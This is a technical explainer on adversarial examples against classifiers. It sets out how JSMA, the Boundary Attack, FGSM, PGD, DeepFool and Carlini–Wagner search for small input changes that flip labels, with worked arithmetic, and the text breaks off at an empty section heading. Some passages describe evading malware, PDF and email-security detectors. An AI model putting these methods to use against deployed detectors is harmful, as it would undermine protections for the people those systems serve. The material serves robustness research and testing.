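# Adversarial perturbations as constrained optimisation: JSMA, the Boundary Attack and what they cost in queries

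## What are adversarial perturbations, and what can an attacker see?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give an answer the attacker wants. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a standard image network, which can recognise a tiger cat but label the same picture a bus after slight changes to its pixel values. Malware authors can also pad a malicious file until a detector passes it as harmless, and spammers were rewording their mail to get past filters long before anyone attacked a deep network.

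An attacker has to search for such a change, and how hard the search is depends heavily on what the attacker can observe. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses the model's internal derivatives, while the Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a class. In a grey-scale image, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit therefore has 784 features. A colour image has three features per pixel.

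In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes the logits Z(x), one raw score per class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1: F(x) = softmax(Z(x)). The label C(x) is the class with the largest entry in F(x). For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is the first class. The probabilities keep almost all the information in the logits, but an attacker who sees only the label loses much of it, and cannot tell whether the first class has a probability of 0.67 or 0.99. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches.

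The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone increases slightly. Engineers train a network by computing gradients with respect to its weights and adjusting the weights accordingly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that an attacker can use gradients to adjust the input instead.

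An invented classifier with four pixels and two classes, A and B, is enough to show this. Let the gap between the logit of A and the logit of B be

gap = x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − x₄ + 0.3

and let a positive gap mean label A. The image (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) has a gap of 1.5, so the classifier calls it A with probability 0.82. The gradient of the gap is (1, −3, 4, −1). Lowering the third pixel is therefore the quickest way towards B, and raising the second comes next. The slopes here are the same for every image because the formula is linear. In a deep network they vary from point to point, so a gradient is a good guide to small steps and a poor one to large steps.

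### Goals and distances

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular one. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of face recognition, where someone avoiding identification only needs to be recognised as somebody else, but an impostor needs to be recognised as one authorised user. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes. When there are more, the difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a randomly chosen class, the easiest class and the hardest.

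Both goals need a limit on the size of the change, since an attacker who may change everything can replace the cat picture with a photograph of a bus. Three measures of size are the most common in the literature. Suppose the attacker of the four-pixel image raises the second pixel from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the third from 0.7 to 0.3, a change of (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0).

- The L0 distance is the number of features changed: 2.
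- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature: 0.4.

The gap drops from 1.5 to −1.0 and the label becomes B. Other changes of the same L2 length look quite different on the other two measures:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | New gap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | B |
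| (0, 0, −0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | B |
| (+0.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1.75 | A |

An attacker who limits the number of pixels changed would choose the second row, and one who limits the change to each pixel would choose the third. The last row is as large as the third on every measure but pushes the gap the wrong way, so direction matters far more than size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect on real handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

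Papers scale distances differently, so published values need care when compared. Szegedy and colleagues divide the squared length by the number of pixels before taking the root, while Brendel and colleagues report the squared length per pixel without taking the root. The first row of the table would score 0.25 by the first method and 0.0625 by the second, instead of 0.5. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 even if all three of its colour values change. They also concede that none of the three distances perfectly measures what a person would notice.

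### From spam filters to deep networks

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its start to 2004 and complain that many papers begin with the work on deep networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, goes back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek followed with a similar result and also analysed how many queries an attacker needs. A linear filter gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, much like the four-pixel formula, so its gradient is the list of weights. The spammer misspells the words that count most heavily against the message and adds words that count in its favour.

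For a while, it seemed that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli attribute this to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers and was too weak against this detector.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, a reposting of their 2013 paper) describes a better attack, which uses the gradient. It represents each PDF by how often certain keywords occur in it. The attacker could add keywords but not delete them, since deletion tends to corrupt the file. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, almost always missed the malware after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks looked much harder to evade, because far from the decision boundary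 their output was so flat that the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack could make progress again when it also pulled each file towards known harmless ones. This is an early instance of what later work calls gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial perturbations still exist.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon from a different starting point. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks respond to, and expected that changing the label would require visible changes to the object or its background. The changes needed were almost invisible. For the image network AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps of an ordinary pixel, and the network classified all the altered pictures they printed as "ostrich". They coined the term "adversarial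 example", and their result drew far more attention than the PDF work had. It also left the impression that the flaw is peculiar to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) disputes this, arguing that linear classifiers have the same problem.

### What the attacker can see

Both 2013 papers computed gradients, which requires a copy of some model. Whether an attacker has one varies a lot in practice.

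A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. A company testing its own malware detector before release has this access, as does anyone who downloads a published model. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

Many online services show users only an output, either a label or a confidence score. Yuan and colleagues name Google Cloud AI and Face++ as examples. If the service returns a score with each answer, an attacker can use a score-based attack. The attacker changes a pixel slightly, sees the probability fall from, say, 0.67 to 0.66, and so measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel without access to the model's internals.

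Other interfaces return only the predicted class. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that virtually every model can produce a score, but that deployed malware detectors often apply a threshold and report only "malicious" or "benign". Brendel and colleagues ran their label-only attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brands and one for celebrities. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, say that commercial interfaces and medical imaging systems deliberately withhold confidences because of privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices. Label-only attacks are difficult because most small changes to the input leave the predicted class unchanged.

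Researchers also call label-only attacks decision-based or hard-label, and group them with score-based attacks as "black-box". That term exaggerates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli note that the attacker still knows what task the classifier performs and, for an image network, that the features are pixels.

An attacker can get around the limits of the target's interface with a transfer attack. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to compute a perturbation, and submits the result to the real target. NIST records that researchers evaded the email protection system of the security firm Proofpoint by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it. Biggio and colleagues had already shown that a substitute trained on just 100 PDF files, with labels supplied by the target, could produce attacks only slightly less successful than those of an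 attacker with perfect knowledge.

It is less clear from the early evidence how reliably perturbations transfer. Szegedy and colleagues write that a "relatively large fraction" of examples fool other networks, but their results for handwritten digits are uneven. Perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units on 6.6% of digits, while those made for the larger network fooled the smaller one on 20.3%. Somewhat larger random noise fooled neither network, so the effect is real. One heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21% to 24% of the same perturbed digits, but it also got 21.2% of its training digits wrong, so those figures are little evidence of transfer. Brendel and colleagues cite later work in which perturbations built on several substitute models at once succeeded up to 100% of the time in certain scenarios.

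Real attackers may not use optimisation. In a study that NIST describes, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

### Counting the cost

Counting forward passes, backward passes and queries is enough to compare attacks. A forward pass computes the model's output once, and a backward pass computes one gradient through the model. A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns, which requires one forward pass.

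A white-box attacker runs forward and backward passes on their own hardware, where nobody else counts them. A query to a remote service runs on someone else's machine and may cost money or attract notice. Papernot and colleagues therefore suggest describing an attacker who relies on such queries by the number of trials allowed, either in total or per unit of time. In a transfer attack, the attacker can use queries to label the substitute model's training data, then do the remaining work on their own hardware.

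A white-box attacker needs one forward and one backward pass to get the slope of one output with respect to all 784 pixels of a digit image. A score-based attacker who estimates those slopes by nudging one pixel at a time needs 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, the count is 150,529. A label-only attacker who tries the same thing will usually get the same label every time and learn almost nothing.

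### Why JSMA and the Boundary Attack

JSMA needs the network's architecture and trained weights, but not its training data. It uses them to compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every model output with respect to every input feature. For a ten-class digit network, the Jacobian has 7,840 derivatives for each image. The Boundary Attack gets one label per query and uses it only to check whether the attacker's goal is met. It also needs a starting input that already meets the goal, but this input can be any distance from the original.

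Papernot and colleagues also list a stronger attacker, who holds the training data as well as the network, and a weaker one, who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs. Among attackers who work directly on the target and choose its inputs, JSMA has close to the most information the model can reveal and the Boundary Attack close to the least. JSMA is also designed to change few features (L0), while the Boundary Attack is designed to reduce the L2 distance, so a difference between their published results reflects the choice of distance as well as the level of access.

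## How is the search written as an optimisation problem?

An attacker can look for the smallest change that alters the label, or set a maximum size and look for the most damaging change within that limit. Both searches are constrained optimisation problems. Each has an objective, the quantity to minimise or maximise, and constraints, the conditions the answer must meet.

### Two forms of the problem

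Let x be the original input, δ the change, D the distance and t the target class. A minimum-norm attack solves

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

For an untargeted attack, the label constraint becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct class. The other constraint, the box constraint, keeps every feature in its valid range. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form, with the L2 distance.

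A maximum-loss attack solves

maximise loss(x + δ)
subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and the same box constraint,

where ε is the size limit and the loss is a number that rises as the model does worse. One common choice is the margin loss, the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. The names vary: Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call the two forms min-radius and max-loss.

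Neither form is convex when the classifier is a neural network. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is comparatively easy because a point that no small step can improve is the best point in the set. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, point out that the minimum-norm form has a convex objective, the distance, but a non-convex set of inputs with the desired label, while the maximum-loss form has a convex permitted region but a non-convex loss. The distance and the permitted region are convex under L2 and L-infinity but not under L0. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one feature, but the point halfway between them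 changes two.

The minimum-norm form is harder to solve than the maximum-loss form. When a step of the search lands outside the permitted region, a maximum-loss attacker can easily project it back, by shrinking the whole change to length ε under L2 or by limiting each feature's change to ε under L-infinity. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, observe that the minimum-norm form's label constraint allows no such simple projection. No formula gives the nearest input with label t, and finding that input is the original problem.

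Solving the maximum-loss form at many limits does also solve the minimum-norm form, though. The largest margin loss within a limit ε cannot decrease as ε grows, because the larger region contains the smaller one. The smallest ε at which it reaches zero is the distance that a minimum-norm attacker wants. If that distance lies between 0 and 1, halving the interval ten times locates it to within 0.001. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes the minimum-norm form as equivalent to the fixed-limit problem for every ε. Zhang and colleagues note that this method is slow, since every limit needs its own optimisation. It also relies on each run finding an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists within the limit. If a run fails at ε = 0.1, the failure doesn't show whether no such perturbation exists or the search missed one.

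The procedure needs a loss whose sign shows whether the label has changed, which cross-entropy does not provide. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is here minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With ten classes, the model always predicts the correct class if its probability is above 0.5 and never does if it is below 0.1. Between those values, the prediction depends on the other classes' probabilities. An input that gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 keeps its label if the other nine classes share the rest equally, while an input that gives it 0.45 is misclassified if one other class has 0.55. Maximising cross-entropy favours the first input, although only the second has a new label.

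### A linear classifier worked by hand

Both forms have exact answers when the classifier is linear and has two classes. Take an invented one with two pixels and

gap = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.8,

where a positive gap again means label A. The image (0.6, 0.8) has a gap of 2. A change δ alters the gap by 4δ₁ + 3δ₂, so the attacker needs this sum to equal −2 to reach the decision boundary, and a hair more to cross it.

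Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits |4δ₁ + 3δ₂| to at most the length of the weights times the length of the change. The weights (4, 3) have length 5, so the change must have length at least 2/5 = 0.4. The change δ = (−0.32, −0.24), which points directly against the weights, achieves this minimum.

If the L-infinity norm limits each pixel's change to m, the gap can fall by at most 4m + 3m = 7m. So m must be at least 2/7, or about 0.286, and lowering both pixels by 2/7 is enough.

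Under L0, changing one pixel is enough if the box allows a large enough change. Lowering the first pixel by 2/4 = 0.5 takes it from 0.6 to 0.1, which is valid. With the same weights, an offset of −0.7 and the image (0.3, 0.5), the gap is again 2, but setting the first pixel to zero reduces it by only 1.2 and setting the second to zero reduces it by only 1.5, so the attacker has to change both. The box also raises the smallest L2 change slightly, from 0.400 to 0.401, because the best change without the box would make the first pixel negative.

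The general rule uses the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that the gap can change per unit of distance:

smallest distance = gap / ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The dual of the Lp norm is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, which gives the 5. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the 7. If the attacker measures the change by L1, the dual is L-infinity, the largest absolute weight, and the smallest change is 2/4 = 0.5, all of it on the first pixel. L0 is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves the number of changed features the same, so it has no dual norm. For a linear classifier, the attacker can instead multiply the size of each weight by the room its pixel has in the useful direction, then count how many of these products, added largest first, it takes to reach the gap.

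The same quantities give the solution to the maximum-loss form. Ignoring the box constraint, the lowest gap within a limit ε is the starting gap minus ε‖w‖\*. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the changes that attain it, which are −εw/‖w‖₂ for L2 and −ε·sign(w) for L-infinity. In the example, an L-infinity limit of 0.2 leaves a gap of 0.6 and the label A, while a limit of 0.3 lowers the gap to −0.1 and changes the label to B. The gap reaches zero at a limit of 2/7, as expected.

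The rule also shows why having many pixels helps the attacker. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 input pixels, each with a weight of size 0.1, and the gap is 2. The absolute weights add up to 78.4, so changing every pixel by 0.026 closes the gap. That is less than seven of the 255 steps of an 8-bit pixel. The L2 distance is 0.71. Under L0, the attacker must change at least 20 pixels, even if each can move across its full range.

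### Replacing the label with a penalty

The rule fails for a deep network, whose slopes are not constant, so the attacker has to search. The label C(x) is constant within each class and jumps at the decision boundary, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary, and cannot guide the search.

The remedy is a function f that varies smoothly, or nearly so, and is zero or negative when the label is t. The difference of logits is an obvious candidate:

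f(x′) = max(highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, 0).

Up to ties, the condition f(x + δ) ≤ 0 is the same as C(x + δ) = t, but f has a slope even when another class scores higher than t. The constraint is still highly nonlinear, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty in the objective. They minimised c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t) within the box, with cross-entropy for the target class as the loss, and searched over c. They described looking for the minimum c that changes the label. This looks like a slip because c multiplies the distance here, so the closest adversarial example should come from the largest c that still works.

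Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the other term:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ) subject to the box constraint.

A larger c puts more weight on changing the label and less on keeping the distance small. In the two-pixel classifier, moving a distance s directly against the weights lowers the gap by 5s, so with the squared L2 distance the attacker minimises s² + c·max(2 − 5s, 0). At c = 0.08 the best s is 0.2, which halves the gap but does not change the label. At c = 0.16 the best s is 0.4, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. It stays at 0.4 for every larger c, because the penalty is already zero at the boundary and going further only adds distance.

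That stability comes from the cut-off at zero. Chan also analyses the penalty without the cut-off, which makes the change proportional to the constant c. In the example, c = 0.16 still gives a change of 0.4, but c = 0.32 gives 0.8, twice the distance needed. With the L1 distance and no box constraint, the version without the cut-off has no minimum once c times the largest weight exceeds 1.

### Does some value of c always work?

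Carlini and Wagner write that the penalty and constrained forms are equivalent, in the sense that their optimal solutions match for some c > 0. This is true for the linear classifier, as the arithmetic above confirms, and Chan shows that the penalised problem is convex in that case. The claim is less straightforward for a neural network.

With the cut-off, the penalty method can still find the true solution when the problem is non-convex. An input closer to the original than the true solution reduces the distance term but adds c times its remaining f. A large enough c makes this penalty outweigh the saving for every such input, provided that f does not vanish faster than the saving does. f can vanish faster if the network is flat where it crosses the boundary. Suppose the gap after moving a distance s is (0.4 − s)·|0.4 − s|, which crosses zero at 0.4 with no slope. The best s is then 0.4c/(1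 + c), which is 0.2 for c = 1 and 0.396 for c = 99. No finite c reaches the boundary, although the shortfall soon becomes trivial.

Without the cut-off, if f is non-convex, there may be no value of c for which the objective is smallest at the decision boundary. Suppose f falls steadily from 2 at the original image to 0 at the boundary, 0.4 units away, then drops to −10 by 0.5 units and stays there. For c below about 0.021, the objective is smallest very close to the original image. For larger c, it is smallest at 0.5 units, where the penalty term is strongly negative. Cross-entropy has no cut-off at the decision boundary, so an attacker who uses it has no general guarantee that a suitable c exists.

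This reasoning applies to the global optimum, which gradient descent may not find. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses but is an approximation for neural networks. Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the difference of logits and values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations became larger. An exact solver would return the same distance for every c past the threshold, so the extra distance most likely comes from gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner attribute it to the early steps, which follow the steepest decrease in f without regard to distance when c is large.

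They advise using the smallest c that changes the label. This gave a distance within 5% of the distance obtained with the best c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%. Despite the equivalence, the distance an attack returns is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest distance. Liang and colleagues add that a penalty method may fail to return an input that meets the label constraint.

Finding c also takes a lot of computation. When Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST for their 2018 paper, the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. No single value suits a whole test set, so the attacker has to search for c separately for each image.

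### Which function should stand in for the label?

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 random instances. For each image, they used binary search to try 20 values of c, running 10,000 steps of descent for each. The table covers five of the seven choices on MNIST, with a randomly chosen target class t. It gives the average L2 distance and the share of attacks that succeeded for each of three ways of enforcing the box constraint. F is a probability, Z is a logit, and i runs over the classes other than t.

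| Function | Change of variables | Clipping inside the function | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy, −log Fₜ plus a constant | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2: max(max Fᵢ − Fₜ, 0) | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f4: max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f6: max(max Zᵢ − Zₜ, 0) | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
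| f7: log(1 + exp(max Zᵢ − Zₜ)) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The averages cover successful attacks only, so the 3.22 for f2 is no triumph: the attack failed on more than half the images, probably the harder ones. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer. It is the worst only among the functions that always succeeded, where its perturbations were about 20% to 27% larger than those from f6. The functions built directly on probabilities, f2 and f4, did much worse because they often found nothing. (The printed formula for f1 has a minus sign in front of the loss, which would push the target's probability down, so anyone implementing it should reverse the sign.)

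They explain this by how the slope changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep later. A very large c is needed to get the descent moving on the flat part, but once the curve steepens, the same c makes the distance term negligible and the attack overshoots. They report an average slope for f1 of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For f4, the average c was about a million.

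This fits f4, which uses the probability itself, but it does not fit cross-entropy for the target class, because the logarithm undoes the flattening. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, work out the gradient:

∇(−log Fₜ) = Σₘ Fₘ∇Zₘ − ∇Zₜ.

If the model assigns a probability Fᵣ close to 1 to some class r other than t, the gradient is close to ∇Zᵣ − ∇Zₜ, the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which is not small. The gradient vanishes only when the probability of t approaches 1.

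When only one rival matters, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(Zᵣ − Zₜ)), which is f7 apart from a constant. Yet the table gives 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.53 for f7. Initial gradients cannot explain the difference, and Carlini and Wagner's figure of 2⁻²⁰ looks more like the gradient of the probability than of its logarithm. Rounding error in the softmax could be the cause, in which case the problem would be in the implementation, not in cross-entropy.

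The flat start does occur when an untargeted attack maximises cross-entropy for the correct class. The gradient is then a weighted sum of logit differences, and the weights add up to 1 − F_y, where F_y is the probability the model gives the correct class. If F_y is 0.999999, the gradient shrinks by a factor of a million. Rony and colleagues describe this problem in their 2018 paper and deal with it by rescaling every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

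Cross-entropy does better in experiments that control the step size. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the total change per step equal for every loss. Cross-entropy reached the target class in 55 steps on average, compared with 95 for Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits, and produced the smallest L2 distance of the four losses tested. Their attacks had no distance penalty, so the result is about the direction of the steps and doesn't show how cross-entropy behaves with a fixed c.

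Liang and colleagues compared the losses in the maximum-loss form, using a self-tuning version of gradient ascent. The percentages are the share of images the model still classified correctly, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

| Images and limit | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Better of the two on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes), L2 ≤ 0.5 | 81.81% | 81.06% | 80.92% |
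| CIFAR-10, L-infinity ≤ 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.71% | 67.33% |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs, 100 classes), L2 ≤ 4.7 | 42.44% | 44.06% | 40.86% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity ≤ 0.016 | 46.78% | 47.54% | 45.20% |

The margin loss works better on the small images, and cross-entropy works better on the photographs. When two runs are feasible, using both losses works better than using either alone.

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but makes the difference of logits 1,000 times larger, and extreme scaling can cause gradient masking. Rony and colleagues (2020) therefore divide the difference by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 10, 8 and 5 and the first class correct, the ratio is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4, and it remains 0.4 at any scale.

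### Keeping the pixels in range

Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser with built-in support for box constraints. Most optimisers for neural networks lack this support, so Carlini and Wagner tried three other ways to handle the constraints.

The simplest way to keep pixel values valid is projected gradient descent, which takes a step and then clips every pixel back to between 0 and 1. This can go wrong with optimisers that use momentum, which carry over part of their previous steps, because clipping moves the point without updating the stored momentum.

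Another option is to leave the variables free and clip inside the function, computing f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). This avoids unexpected jumps in the variables, but the optimiser can get stuck. If a pixel drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and small changes around 1.3 don't change f. The slope of f with respect to that pixel is zero, so f does nothing to move the pixel back, even if a lower value would help.

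The last is a change of variables. The attacker optimises an unrestricted number uᵢ for each pixel and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1. Setting u = 0 gives 0.5, u = 1 gives 0.88 and u = 3 gives 0.998. But the pixel changes slowly with u near the ends of the range. Its slope at value p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at mid-grey and about 0.005 at 0.998. A perfectly black or white pixel would need an infinite u, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly.

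The choice of method matters less than the choice of f, at least among the functions that work. With the difference of logits as f, the average distance was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with the change of variables and 4.11 with clipping inside the function. Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables for their L2 attack, although clipping after each step did slightly better in this test.

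The box constraint also doesn't capture the fact that real image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round. Their perturbations are so small that rounding can undo them. When that happens, Carlini and Wagner search nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed.

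## How do attacks with gradients solve it?

White-box attacks range from one gradient step to hundreds of thousands of steps per image. An invented two-pixel classifier with a curved decision boundary shows what the extra steps buy. Let

gap = x₁x₂ − 0.12,

where a positive gap again means label A. The image (0.8, 0.6) has a gap of 0.36. Under L2, the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.69, 0.17), at a distance of 0.440. The gradient of the gap is (x₂, x₁), which varies from point to point.

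### Climbing the loss within a fixed limit

The cheapest solver is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss at the original image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇loss(x)).

A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target class instead. Both versions need one forward and one backward pass. For a linear classifier with two classes, this step is the exact L-infinity solution, apart from the box constraint. In a deep network, the gradient at the original image may no longer be accurate once the pixels have moved. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) adds that FGSM always moves by the full ε, so it leaves most of the permitted region unexplored.

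Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient g at each new point. With a step size α, the updates are:

- L-infinity: δ ← δ + α·sign(g), then limit each entry of δ to between −ε and ε.
- L2: δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂, then shrink δ to length ε if it is longer.

The attacker then clips any pixel outside its valid range. Clipping moves a pixel back towards its original value, so it cannot break the size limit. K steps require K forward and K backward passes.

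In the curved example, suppose the L2 limit is 0.45, just above the true minimum. A single step of that length along the gradient leaves a gap of 0.007, so the label is still A. PGD with steps of 0.15 crosses the boundary on its fifth step. Its first three steps use up the permitted length, and the last two move along the edge of the permitted region to a better direction.

PGD's results depend on the step size and the number of steps. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the run and adds momentum. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, runs APGD five times by default for 100 steps each, which takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image for one loss. Liang and colleagues tried more steps on 88 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet-100 images and found that the default often stops too early and that the number of steps needed varies widely between images. Many attacks still use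 PGD's basic method with few steps. *SDM* (2026), for example, uses the same L2 projection and reports results for 10 and 20 iterations.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the distance formula for a linear classifier over and over. With two classes, each step treats the current slopes as constant and jumps to where the gap would then be zero:

δ ← δ − (gap / ‖∇gap‖₂²)·∇gap.

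The length of this jump is gap/‖∇gap‖₂, the distance given in the previous section. The attack stops when the label changes. Since it can end up almost exactly on the boundary, it multiplies the final change by 1.02 to cross it.

In the curved example, the gap falls from 0.36 to 0.062, 0.004 and 0.00001 in three steps. DeepFool converges this quickly because it is applying Newton's method for finding a root. The total change has length 0.459, about 4% more than the minimum. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but their sum need not be the shortest from the original image. At the nearest boundary point, the change points directly against the gradient, but at (0.54, 0.22), where DeepFool stops, the two are visibly misaligned. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the optimum.

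With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the gap between the current class and every other class, divides each gap by the length of its gradient, and steps towards the class with the smallest ratio. For ten classes, a step takes one forward pass and nine backward passes, one per gap. The L-infinity version instead divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, again the dual norm, and moves every pixel by the same amount. Rescaling the logits doesn't change these steps, because it multiplies each gap and its gradient by the same factor.

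On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the L2 length of the image and took 1.1 seconds each. Szegedy and colleagues' penalty method took more than 50 seconds to reach 2.4%. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, the averages were 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM, although FGSM was ten times faster. This 25-fold difference overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM limits the L-infinity distance, not L2. FGSM also had to use one ε for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so easy images received as large a change as hard ones.

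### Carlini and Wagner's search over c

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack uses far more computation per image. It minimises the penalised objective from the previous section, ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with the tanh change of variables and the difference of logits as f, except that f stops falling at −κ instead of zero. A κ of zero requires only a change of label, while a larger κ requires a more confident mistake. For a fixed c, the attack starts near the original image and adjusts the unrestricted variables u with Adam, an optimiser that uses momentum and sets a separate step size for each variable. The attack then runs again with a smaller c if it succeeded, or a larger c if it failed.

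Their comparison of objectives ran 10,000 iterations for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes per image and target. Much of that was a safety margin, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also restart from random points no further from the original than the best adversarial example so far, but each restart requires another run.

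Replacing L2 with L-infinity in this objective works badly. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the gradient of the distance penalises only the first change. Carlini and Wagner found that the descent soon got stuck, oscillating between two poor solutions.

### Adjusting the limit during the run

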